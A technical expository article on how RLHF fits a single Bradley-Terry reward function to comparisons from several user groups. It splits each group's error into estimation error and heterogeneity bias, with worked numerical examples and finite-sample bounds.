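# Estimation error and heterogeneity bias when one reward function is learned for several user groups

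## How one reward function is learned from many people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers fit a scoring rule, the reward function, to a large collection of these picks, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The method is useful when choosing between two answers is much easier than writing the ideal one.

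The people who compare responses differ in taste and in what they need from an answer, but the standard method fits one reward function to all of their comparisons together. The landmark case was InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built on GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 comparisons. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts and all went into one dataset. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general. The fitting step has hardly changed since, and the same loss function appears in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*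 (2026).

### Comparisons and rewards

In a comparison, one person judges which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person prefers GPT-4's answer but gives no reason, so the choice could reflect a preference for correct, long or cautious answers.

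A reward function r(x, y) turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number, higher for better responses. The simplest useful form is linear:

r(x, y) = θ·ψ(x, y)

Here ψ(x, y) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response together, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. Suppose ψ had only two features, one for how positive a response's tone is and one for how concise it is. Then θ = (2, 0) would reward only a positive tone, and θ = (0, 2) would reward only conciseness.

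Real reward models use far more features, and nobody chooses them by hand. Developers take a trained language model, remove its last layer and use the numbers that the rest of the network computes for the text as features. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat ψ as fixed and only θ as unknown. This is a simplification because, as they note, the InstructGPT training could change the features too. It keeps the mathematics short and doesn't affect how the fit handles people who disagree.

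### The Bradley-Terry model

Rewards are numbers and choices are clicks, so the method needs a rule that connects them. The rule also has to allow for inconsistency, because people do not always pick the response that they would usually favour. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

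The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal reward, each wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula.

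The reward difference is also the logarithm of the odds, so odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people choose response a over b at 3 to 1, and b over c at 2 to 1, the model forces the odds of a over c to be 6 to 1. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of choice probabilities if and only if, for each prompt, every response can be given a positive number such that the odds in every observed pair are the ratio of the two numbers. Real choices may not meet this condition. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its possible parameter values reproduces the true choice probabilities.

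### Fitting θ to the data

With a linear reward, the difference in reward between two responses is θ times a difference in features. Write

Δψ = ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)

so that the Bradley-Terry probability becomes σ(θ·Δψ). Let c be 1 if the person preferred y₁ and 0 if the person preferred y₂. Maximum likelihood then picks the θ under which the n observed choices were most probable. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a minimisation of the cross-entropy, or log-loss:

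L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [cᵢ log σ(θ·Δψᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·Δψᵢ))]

The minimiser is the empirical estimate, θ̂. The fit is a logistic regression with feature differences as the predictors and no intercept.

The loss is small when a confident prediction is right and large when it is wrong. Suppose θ gives y₁ an 88% chance. If the person chooses y₁, the comparison adds 0.13 to the sum, and if the person chooses y₂, it adds 2.13. A 50% prediction adds 0.69 either way. During training, each comparison moves θ along its own Δψ in proportion to c − σ(θ·Δψ), the difference between the person's choice and the probability θ currently predicts. Comparisons that θ already predicts well barely move it. θ stops changing when the contributions from all the comparisons sum to zero.

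In practice n overstates the amount of independent information. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking were strongly correlated. When they shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as separate items, the correlation caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass, so they instead processed all the comparisons from each prompt together.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss equals a constant plus an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two agree. With unlimited data, the fit therefore converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities, and recovers them exactly if some θ matches them. If none does, which model is closest depends on which pairs people compared, because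 pairs that appear more often get more weight in the average.

### Only differences in reward can be learned

The loss depends on θ only through θ·Δψ, the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response changes no choice probability. The added amount can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt.

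Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect on θ with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so the first weight in θ is multiplied by zero. As a result, θ = (5, 2) and θ = (−100, 2) predict the same choices, and no number of comparisons between these responses can distinguish them. Researchers usually choose among such values by convention. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to add up to zero and limit its length, while Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that answers written by labelers scored zero on average.

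Choosing a convention adds no information. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes another limit: comparisons support conclusions only about items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If people have compared poems only with poems and essays only with essays, the fitted scores give little basis for ranking a poem against an essay.

The parameter θ therefore matters only through θ·Δψ, the reward difference it assigns to a pair, where Δψ = ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂) is the vector of feature differences. Two parameters that give the same θ·Δψ on every pair are equivalent here, even if their entries differ. The length of θ still matters, because doubling θ makes choices more predictable without changing any ranking. For example, an 88% preference becomes a 98% one.

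### Pooling several groups

Suppose the people belong to groups. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) uses the simplest setup, in which users are divided into clusters and everyone in a cluster has the same preference vector. More generally, θ_g can stand for the parameter that unlimited data from group g alone would give, even if the group's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The group share w_g is the fraction of the pooled comparisons that comes from group g, so a group with a tenth of the users that supplies a third of the comparisons has a share of one third.

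Groups can differ in what they like or only in how consistently they choose it. Liu and colleagues describe a family of models for the second case, in which annotators share a reward function but each has a personal multiplier on reward differences, which is higher for people whose choices follow the reward more closely. Such annotators would all rank any two responses the same way. Disagreement about the ranking is harder to accommodate. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built an example of such disagreement from film reviews, with a majority that wanted positive sentiment and hardly cared about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and hardly cared about sentiment.

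Pooling puts all these comparisons into one dataset and drops the group label. Even where the developer has kept a record of who judged what, the loss above has no term for it. Let p_g be the probability that a member of group g prefers y₁. Then a comparison drawn at random from the pool favours y₁ with probability

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ_g w_g p_g(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)

This is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share, and Chakraborty and colleagues treat it as the quantity a single reward function has to match. The formula assumes that every group judges the same mix of prompts and pairs. If lawyers supply most of the judgements on legal questions, for example, the weights depend on the prompt, as they do in *MiCRo* (2025).

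In an example with the earlier toy features, the majority, three quarters of people, has θ = (2, 0), and the remaining quarter has θ = (0, 2). Response y₁ is one unit more positive and one unit less concise than y₂, so Δψ = (1, −1). The majority prefers y₁ with probability 88% and the minority with probability 12%. The pooled probability is the weighted average of these two probabilities, 69%. Averaging the reward differences (2 and −2) with the same weights would give 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

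A population of identical people, all with a reward difference of 0.8, would produce the same 69% on this pair. A developer looking only at the pooled choices therefore cannot tell whether everyone mildly prefers y₁ or whether most people like it a lot and some dislike it just as much. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), the standard fit treats variation between users as noise around a ranking they all share.

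Agreement rates also can't show whether labelers disagree because their choices are noisy or because their preferences differ. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. Identical labelers who each picked the same favourite with a probability of about 84% would agree that often, but so would a workforce in which 84% always picked one response and 16% always picked the other. One reward function describes the first workforce well, but in the second it is wrong every time for about one labeler in six.

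### From the reward to a trained model

Once θ̂ is in hand, developers train the language model against it. A policy π(y | x) is the model seen as a set of probabilities over responses, and π_ref is the starting model. The usual objective is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β, the KL penalty strength, sets its weight. Without it, training can drive the policy towards odd responses that score well only because the reward function is wrong about them. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Comparing two responses to the same prompt, one finds that training multiplies the starting odds of y₁ over y₂ by

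e^(θ·Δψ/β)

Again, only the difference in reward matters, and a small β magnifies it. In the toy example, the fitted reward difference is 0.8 and β = 0.5, so training multiplies the odds of the long, positive response over the short one by about five. Under the minority's own reward, the same training would have divided those odds by about 55.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward function. This does not avoid the difficulty. The likelihood is still the Bradley-Terry one, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of r, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) observes that DPO and several of its successors still assume a single reward.

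Members of every group get a model trained on the same θ̂, whichever route developers take. Liu and colleagues argue that statisticians must first decide what to estimate: an average over everyone, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility, or some robust compromise. For members of group g, the obvious parameter to compare θ̂ with is θ_g. How far is θ̂ from θ_g, and how much of that distance comes from having only n comparisons rather than from fitting one parameter to people who want different things?

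## Splitting a group's error at the pooled optimum

Answering that requires a third parameter, the one the pooled fit would reach with unlimited comparisons. We use it to split the difference between θ̂ and θ_g into two parts.

### Three losses and their minimisers

Let L_g(θ) be the log-loss that θ incurs, on average, when a random member of group g makes a comparison:

L_g(θ) = −E[p_g log σ(θ·Δψ) + (1 − p_g) log(1 − σ(θ·Δψ))]

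The expectation runs over prompts and pairs of responses. A comparison drawn at random from the pool comes from group g with probability w_g, so its expected loss is the weighted sum

L̄(θ) = Σ_g w_g L_g(θ)

The loss L(θ) that developers actually minimise is an average over the n comparisons they have, and it approximates L̄(θ). Each of these functions has its own minimiser:

- the empirical estimate θ̂ minimises L(θ)
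- the pooled optimum θ̄ minimises L̄(θ)
- the group optimum θ_g minimises L_g(θ)

Only θ̂ can be computed from the data. The other two are properties of the population, and θ̄ also depends on the group shares, so recruiting a different mix of people changes it.

The definitions require a unique, finite minimiser. If the features allow more than one, a convention must pick one. If every member of a group always picks the same response, no finite minimiser exists, because lengthening a θ that favours the chosen responses always improves the fit, and L_g(θ) falls towards zero without reaching it. Limiting the length of θ, as Zhu and colleagues do, ensures that the minimiser is finite.

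### The identity

Subtract θ̄ from θ̂ and add it back:

θ̂ − θ_g = (θ̂ − θ̄) + (θ̄ − θ_g)

The total error of the pooled reward for group g, θ̂ − θ_g, is the sum of the estimation error, θ̂ − θ̄, and the heterogeneity bias, θ̄ − θ_g.

The split is trivial algebra and would hold with any other vector in place of θ̄. The choice of θ̄ is useful because θ̂ converges to it as data accumulate, typically at a rate of 1/√n, while neither θ̄ nor θ_g depends on the sample. The estimation error is also the same vector for every group, because the groups share one θ̂. Group g's total error minus group h's is therefore exactly θ_h − θ_g, whatever the sample.

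Chakraborty and colleagues use this split to prove Lemma 1 in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They start from the gap between the maximum-likelihood estimate and a group's own parameter, then add and subtract the pooled optimum. They set the estimation error to zero by assuming "the idealistic setting of infinite data" and derive a lower bound on the remaining term. The assumption suits their purpose, which is to show that a single reward fails some group even under the best conditions, but a developer with a few hundred comparisons cannot assume that the estimation error is small.

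The identity doesn't require the pooled optimum to reproduce the mixture of the groups' choice probabilities exactly, though their argument also assumes this. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) treats the standard fit as maximum likelihood on a misspecified model. θ̄ is then only the closest available parameter, but the same two terms still add up to the total error.

Other work on reward learning divides the error similarly, using upper bounds. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that must infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals, with an imperfect model. Their bound on the error of a Bradley-Terry reward has a sampling term that falls as 1/√n, a mismatch term from the faulty inference, and a term for the regularisation that stabilises the fit. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization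 and Preference Aggregation* (2024) sorts users into clusters, and its bound adds the discrepancy between each user and the user's cluster to several terms that shrink with the number of comparisons. These bounds limit the error to at most the sum of their terms, whereas the identity is exact but doesn't bound either of its parts.

### An example with two groups and one question

Suppose everyone compares the same two responses, A and B, and the features differ by one unit, so that Δψ = 1 and θ is a single number. The majority, 80% of the pool, has θ = +1 and chooses A with probability 0.731. The remaining 20% have θ = −1 and choose A with probability 0.269. The pooled probability is

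p̄ = 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

The pooled optimum is the number whose logistic function gives this probability:

θ̄ = log(p̄/(1 − p̄)) = 0.569

The pooled optimum, 0.569, is slightly below 0.6, the weighted average of the two groups' parameters. The heterogeneity bias is 0.569 − 1 = −0.431 for the majority and 0.569 + 1 = +1.569 for the minority. The pooled optimum therefore understates how much the majority likes A and has the wrong sign for the minority.

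To find the estimation error, let p̂ be the share of the n comparisons that went to A. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of such a share as p̄(1 − p̄)/n, here 0.231/n, when each label comes from a randomly drawn annotator. For a given n, the variance depends only on the pooled probability p̄, so it is the same whether people waver or firmly disagree with each other.

The empirical estimate is θ̂ = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Near p̄, a small change in p̂ changes the log-odds by 1/(p̄(1 − p̄)) times as much, so the standard error of θ̂ is approximately

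1/√(n p̄(1 − p̄)) = 2.08/√n

The standard error is 0.208 at n = 100 and 0.021 at n = 10,000. It equals the size of the majority's bias at about 23 comparisons and the size of the minority's bias at about two. The minority figure shouldn't be taken literally, because two people agree with each other 54% of the time, and θ̂ is then infinite. But it does indicate that bias dominates the minority's error in all but the smallest samples.

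A developer who pays for 10,000 comparisons instead of 100 gets a pooled estimate that is ten times as precise, but the parameter being estimated still predicts a 64% chance of A for people who choose A 27% of the time.

### Squared error

The identity concerns one sample. To describe typical performance, square both sides and average over all the samples of size n that the developer might have drawn:

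E‖θ̂ − θ_g‖² = E‖θ̂ − θ̄‖² + ‖θ̄ − θ_g‖² + 2(E[θ̂] − θ̄)·(θ̄ − θ_g)

At large n, this is the usual sum of variance and squared bias. The cross-term on the right would be zero if E[θ̂] equaled θ̄. In logistic regression the two differ slightly because the log-odds are a nonlinear function of p̂. In the example, E[θ̂] exceeds θ̄ by about 0.60/n.

The cross-term therefore shrinks like 1/n, as does the variance. As n grows, it becomes negligible beside the squared bias but remains a constant fraction of the variance. To leading order, at n = 100, the variance is 0.043 for both groups. The majority has a squared bias of 0.185 and a cross-term of −0.005. The minority has a squared bias of 2.463 and a cross-term of +0.019. Dropping the cross-term changes neither group's total by more than about 2%, but a developer who dropped it when estimating only the sampling part of the minority's error would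 be off by more than 40% of the variance.

In textbooks, "bias" usually means the distance from the truth to the average estimate, E[θ̂], but here it means the distance to θ̄. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that the two ways of splitting the error differ in general. The error due to a finite sample contributes to the variance, but it also shifts the average estimate, and that shift counts towards the textbook bias. The two agree for ordinary least squares, where the average estimate is exactly the best linear fit, and they nearly agree here once n is large. The advantage of using θ̄ is that the heterogeneity bias is one fixed number, whereas a bias measured from E[θ̂] changes with the sample size.

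The pooled optimum θ̄ stays fixed only while the mix of annotators does. *HERO* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of generative models, likewise divides mean-squared error into bias and variance and lists annotator heterogeneity as one source of bias. Another source is a labeler pool whose composition changes between rounds. In reward learning, a second batch of comparisons from a differently composed workforce reduces the estimation error but also moves θ̄.

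### Log-loss

A distance between parameters is hard to interpret when θ has thousands of entries, and it is infinite for a group that never wavers. The loss version avoids both difficulties. Group g's excess loss is how much worse θ̂ predicts the group's choices than θ_g does, and it splits at the same point:

L_g(θ̂) − L_g(θ_g) = [L_g(θ̂) − L_g(θ̄)] + [L_g(θ̄) − L_g(θ_g)]

The heterogeneity part, L_g(θ̄) − L_g(θ_g), can't be negative, because θ_g has the lowest loss of any parameter for that group. In the example it is 0.019 for the majority and 0.283 for the minority, almost 15 times as much.

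The estimation part, L_g(θ̂) − L_g(θ̄), is meant to measure the harm done by having too little data. It can be negative because θ̄ minimises the pool's loss, not each group's. At θ̄ the slope of the loss is −0.092 for the majority, which would gain from a slightly higher θ, and +0.370 for the minority, which would gain from a lower one. These slopes cancel when weighted by the group shares, because θ̄ is the pooled optimum. Any small sampling error in θ̂ therefore lowers the loss of one group and makes its estimation part negative.

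Suppose 68 out of 100 people choose A, when about 64 were expected. The estimate is then θ̂ = 0.754, which is closer to the majority's +1 than θ̄ is. Relative to θ̄, the majority's loss falls by 0.013 and the minority's rises by 0.072. Weighted by the groups' shares, the net effect is an increase of 0.004. This weighted sum can never be negative, because θ̄ minimizes the pooled loss. So if sampling error lowers one group's loss, it raises the combined loss of the others by at least as much, after weighting by share.

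Most of the random variation in the estimation part cancels over many samples, leaving an average of about 0.44/n for the majority and 0.72/n for the minority, where n is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the minority therefore loses about 0.007 to sampling error and 0.283 to pooling.

Luck matters more if error depends only on which response the model ranks first. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's prediction error into noise, bias and variance to find out why classifiers of income, hospital mortality and book reviews served some groups worse than others. When they count only whether predictions are right or wrong, variance is subtracted from the error wherever the typical prediction is wrong, as it is for the minority in the example. With ten comparisons, about 11% of samples contain more votes for B than for A,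 and a developer who draws one of these gives the minority its preferred ranking. Such samples are rarer with more comparisons, so collecting more data leaves the minority slightly worse off by this measure.

Log-loss can also be split into two parts that are both non-negative on average. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) extends the bias-variance decomposition from squared error to a family of losses that includes log-loss, and *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) proves that, up to a change of variables, no loss outside the family allows an equally clean one. For a linear Bradley-Terry model, this decomposition is centred on the parameter E[θ̂], and its bias again varies with n. Splitting at the pooled optimum instead keeps the heterogeneity term constant, which is more useful for judging what more data can and can't repair, even though the other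 term is occasionally negative.

### Label noise

Even at θ_g, where estimation error and heterogeneity bias are both zero, predictions of the group's choices are often wrong. Members of the majority pick B 27% of the time, and even a perfectly known reward function can't be used to predict when. In the example, this unpredictability amounts to a log-loss of 0.582 in either group, and learning separate rewards would not reduce it.

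Adding the noise gives the full loss of θ̂ for each group. For the sample in which 68 people out of 100 chose A, it looks like this:

| Part of the log-loss | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise, L_g(θ_g) | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Heterogeneity, L_g(θ̄) − L_g(θ_g) | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Estimation, L_g(θ̂) − L_g(θ̄) | −0.013 | 0.072 |
| Total, L_g(θ̂) | 0.588 | 0.937 |

A developer needs group labels to draw up this table. Heterogeneity accounts for 0.072 of the pooled loss of 0.654 at θ̄ (0.8 × 0.019 + 0.2 × 0.283), but a developer without the labels would mistake the whole loss for noise. Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, some of which a developer could measure. Group membership is one such variable in a pooled dataset.

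The split could also be far more uneven. *Judging with Confidence* considers the special case in which every annotator has a fixed judgement on each pair. If one group, with 64% of the annotators, always chose A and another, with 36%, always chose B, the noise would be zero and heterogeneity would account for the whole 0.654.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models actual annotators' labelling errors against two standards. Ambiguous items were about nine times more likely to be mislabelled when judged by a consensus label, but ambiguity was associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.68) when judged by each annotator's own self-evaluation. People who depart from the consensus on an ambiguous item may therefore be reporting their own view accurately. The ninefold figure needs some caution because the measure of ambiguity was derived from the pattern of annotations, so it is bound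 to track disagreement to some degree. The reversal under self-evaluation is harder to explain in that way.

### A reward class too weak for any one group

A reward function can also fail a group because its features cannot express what the group wants. Suppose a group prefers answers of about 200 words, and the reward's only feature is length in hundreds of words. Half of the group's comparisons are between 100 and 200 words, and half are between 200 and 300. The group chooses the 200-word answer 88% of the time, so it chooses the longer answer in 88% of the first half and 12% of the second. The best single weight on length is therefore θ_g = 0, which predicts 50% for every comparison and gives a log-loss of 0.693. Predicting the true probabilities would give 0.365.

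Neither estimation error nor heterogeneity bias can cause this shortfall, because there is only one group here and the data are unlimited. Brown and Ali call it the approximation error, the extra loss of the best model in a restricted class over the best possible prediction. Zolnouri and Cayci also assume a linear reward and note that a more general one would add such a term to their bound. Excess loss omits the approximation error because it compares θ̂ with the group's own best θ rather than with the truth. In the table above, the approximation error is zero because both groups follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With a weaker model, the top row would include it along with the noise.

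Thus an error that persists with unlimited data does not prove that preferences differ. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), Sun, Xu and Wei analyse a small transformer that takes a new person's comparisons and predicts that person's next choice. As the number of comparisons grows, the trained weights converge to their best values, but the predictions can stay wrong for some people no matter how many comparisons they supply. This happens because the network decodes its summary of a person's choices with one fixed linear map, while the relation between the summary and θ is nonlinear.

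Weak features can produce heterogeneity bias even between groups that agree. Suppose two groups share the taste for 200 words, but one sees only comparisons of 100 against 200 and the other only comparisons of 200 against 300. With length as the feature, the group optima are +2 and −2. If the groups have equal shares, the pooled optimum is 0 and each group has a bias of size 2, although members of both groups would make the same choices if shown the same comparisons. If the feature is instead distance from 200 words, the two optima coincide and the bias disappears. This change of feature would not reconcile groups that wanted different lengths.

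## How the estimation error shrinks

The estimation error θ̂ − θ̄ falls roughly as 1/√n, but how fast it falls in practice depends on the number of features, which pairs people compared, and how many different people compared them. The simplest result, from Zhu and colleagues, is for a population without groups. They assume that all choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with one true parameter, θ*. Every θ_g and the pooled optimum θ̄ then equal θ*, so the only error is estimation error.

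### The bound when everyone shares one reward

Suppose the reward has d features, no feature vector is longer than L, and neither θ* nor θ̂ is longer than B. The feature differences of the compared pairs define a matrix

Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ Δψᵢ Δψᵢᵀ

which gives a way of measuring the length of an error v:

‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀ Σ_D v)

If the comparisons cover every direction in which θ can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

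‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

Here C is a fixed constant and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The lemma is printed with LB in the exponents, but the proof uses 2LB, which is right because the difference between two vectors of length L can be as long as 2L.)

The norm ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs that people compared, because vᵀΣ_D v equals the average of (v·Δψᵢ)² over the data. The bound on this error halves when the number of comparisons, n, quadruples, since the factor γ doesn't depend on n.

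The proof starts from the curvature of the loss. A single comparison's loss curves only along its own Δψ, by an amount σ(θ·Δψ)(1 − σ(θ·Δψ)). This is 0.25 when θ predicts a coin flip and approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty. Since θ·Δψ always lies between −2LB and 2LB, the curvature never drops below γ. Writing v for θ̂ − θ*, we get

L(θ̂) ≥ L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)·v + (γ/2)‖v‖²_Σ

This is strong convexity: away from θ*, the loss lies above its tangent by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance. But θ̂ minimises L, so L(θ̂) can't exceed L(θ*), and the quadratic term can't exceed −∇L(θ*)·v. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

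‖v‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ) ‖∇L(θ*)‖_Σ⁻¹

where the norm on the right uses the inverse of Σ_D. What remains is to show that the slope of the loss at the true parameter is small. That slope is

∇L(θ*) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [cᵢ − σ(θ*·Δψᵢ)] Δψᵢ

Each bracket is the gap between a choice and its true probability. It averages zero, its variance is at most 1/4, and it is independent of the other brackets, so the terms mostly cancel. The expected squared norm of the slope is therefore at most

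(1/4n²) Σᵢ Δψᵢᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ Δψᵢ = d/(4n)

because the sum equals nd whatever the features are. This is where the d in the bound comes from. A standard inequality for sums of independent terms converts the average into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ, at the price of the log(1/δ). According to Zhu and colleagues, a matching lower bound shows that the rate is the best possible.

Suppose a developer fits a reward function on the d = 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, using n = 100,000 independent comparisons. *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) sets out the large-sample theory, in which the average excess log-loss of a correctly specified fit is d/(2n), or 0.020 in this case. The typical error in a reward difference is at least 2√(d/n), or about 0.40. A million comparisons would reduce these figures to 0.002 and 0.13. With GPT-3's 12,288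 features, the developer would need three times as many comparisons to do equally well.

The factor 1/γ makes the bound look much worse than that. If the largest possible reward difference is 4, which corresponds to a 98% preference, 1/γ is already 57, and it grows exponentially with that difference. Much of this is because the bound covers every possible dataset. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) shows that if the predictors are Gaussian and the model is correct, the excess loss is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, which does not increase with the strength of preferences. Strong preferences instead increase the sample needed for θ̂ to exist. That sample grows in proportion to the length of θ* times (d + log(1/δ)), because more features and stronger preferences both make it more likely that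 some θ fits every choice in the data perfectly, in which case there is no finite minimiser.

Near this threshold, θ̂ exists but its norm tends to be too large. It may rank responses well even though its predicted probabilities are overconfident. This overconfidence matters when a policy is trained with a KL penalty, because the trained policy's odds of choosing one response over another depend on the size of the reward difference as well as its sign.

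The analysis so far treats the features as fixed. For a nonlinear reward, such as a network whose inner layers also change during training, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term that doesn't vanish as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. The term reflects a limitation of the proof and isn't evidence that estimates of such rewards stop improving with more data.

### Directions that few comparisons cover

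The norm ‖v‖_Σ measures only errors that change the reward difference on some compared pair. If v·Δψᵢ = 0 for every compared pair, then ‖v‖_Σ = 0 however large v is, and the bound allows θ̂ to be wrong by any multiple of v. Some of these errors are harmless because they don't change the reward difference on any pair, compared or not. Others change it on pairs that nobody compared but whose members the trained model will have to choose between.

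Zhu and colleagues discuss the case in which every response has its own weight. The responses then form a network, with a link between any two that have been compared. If the network is connected, requiring the weights to sum to zero removes any ambiguity the comparisons leave. If it splits into two unconnected parts, the offset between the parts stays undetermined, however many comparisons are made within each part.

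Their general bound covers these cases by replacing Σ_D with Σ_D + λI, for some small positive λ, so that errors in every direction count toward the norm. This adds a term λB² under the square root. In a direction without data, the bound adds little to the assumption that θ has length at most B.

The estimate can also be wrong in a direction that has some data, but too little. Zhu and colleagues construct four responses with features (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a true parameter of (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The fourth response is the best, with a reward of 0.1, and the first two are bad, with rewards of −0.9 and −1. People compare the first response with the second n − 1 times and the second with the third only once, so all the information about the first weight comes from that one comparison. With probability 0.27, people prefer the worse response in that comparison, and θ̂ gives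 the first weight the wrong sign. A policy that always picks the top-scoring response will then choose one of the two bad ones.

The expected loss in this example stays above 0.1 for every n > 1. This is consistent with the √(d/n) bound, because an error of size 1 in the first weight affects one pair in n and so contributes only 1/√n to the norm. Adding comparisons between the first two responses makes the norm smaller but doesn't improve the choice.

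Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic estimate, which scores each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the plain estimate θ̂ is enough when the training objective includes a KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum never changes the starting model's probability of a response by more than a factor of e^(1/β), so the policy can't put all its probability on a response that scores well by accident. In Zhu and colleagues' example it can, because they evaluate policies without a penalty.

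This result is less reassuring when β is small, because the factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The same factor multiplies the regret bound that Wu and colleagues prove for training with fresh comparisons. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still lists sparse data as a cause of over-optimisation under the KL penalty, because the reward has to extrapolate beyond the compared responses and training moves the policy to where the extrapolation is wrong. Both papers also assume that the true preferences belong to the class being fitted, which is generally false when a single Bradley-Terry reward is fitted to groups with different preferences.

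### When the groups differ

The last step of the proof fails with several groups. It requires the choices on each pair to match their predicted probability on average. With several groups, the choices on a pair average to the pooled probability p̄, and usually no θ reproduces p̄ on every pair, so there is no true parameter against which the bound can measure error.

The pooled optimum can take its place. At θ̄ the slope of the expected loss is zero, so

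E[(p̄ − σ(θ̄·Δψ)) Δψ] = 0

The misfits on individual pairs remain, but they cancel over the whole distribution of pairs. This property is weaker than the one the proof used before, which let Zhu and colleagues hold the list of pairs fixed and treat only the choices as random. Under misspecification, the proof must treat the pairs as random too, because a batch with too many pairs of one kind shifts θ̂ towards values that fit those pairs.

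White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave the general account of what happens to a likelihood fit when the model is wrong. The estimate converges to a well-defined limit, here θ̄, but the usual tests become invalid. White credits two earlier statisticians, Berk and Huber, with first asking, independently, whether such an estimate converges. The variance around the limit has what statisticians call the sandwich form:

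Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n

H is the curvature of the pooled loss L̄ at θ̄. J is the average of s sᵀ, where s is the slope that a single random comparison contributes at θ̄. In other words, J measures how violently individual comparisons pull on the estimate and H how firmly the loss holds it in place. If the model is correct, the two matrices are equal and the variance reduces to H⁻¹/n. With σ short for σ(θ̄·Δψ), some algebra for the Bradley-Terry fit gives

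J − H = E[(p̄ − σ)(1 − 2σ) Δψ Δψᵀ]

Pairs on which the pooled reward is overconfident increase the variance, and pairs on which it is underconfident reduce it.

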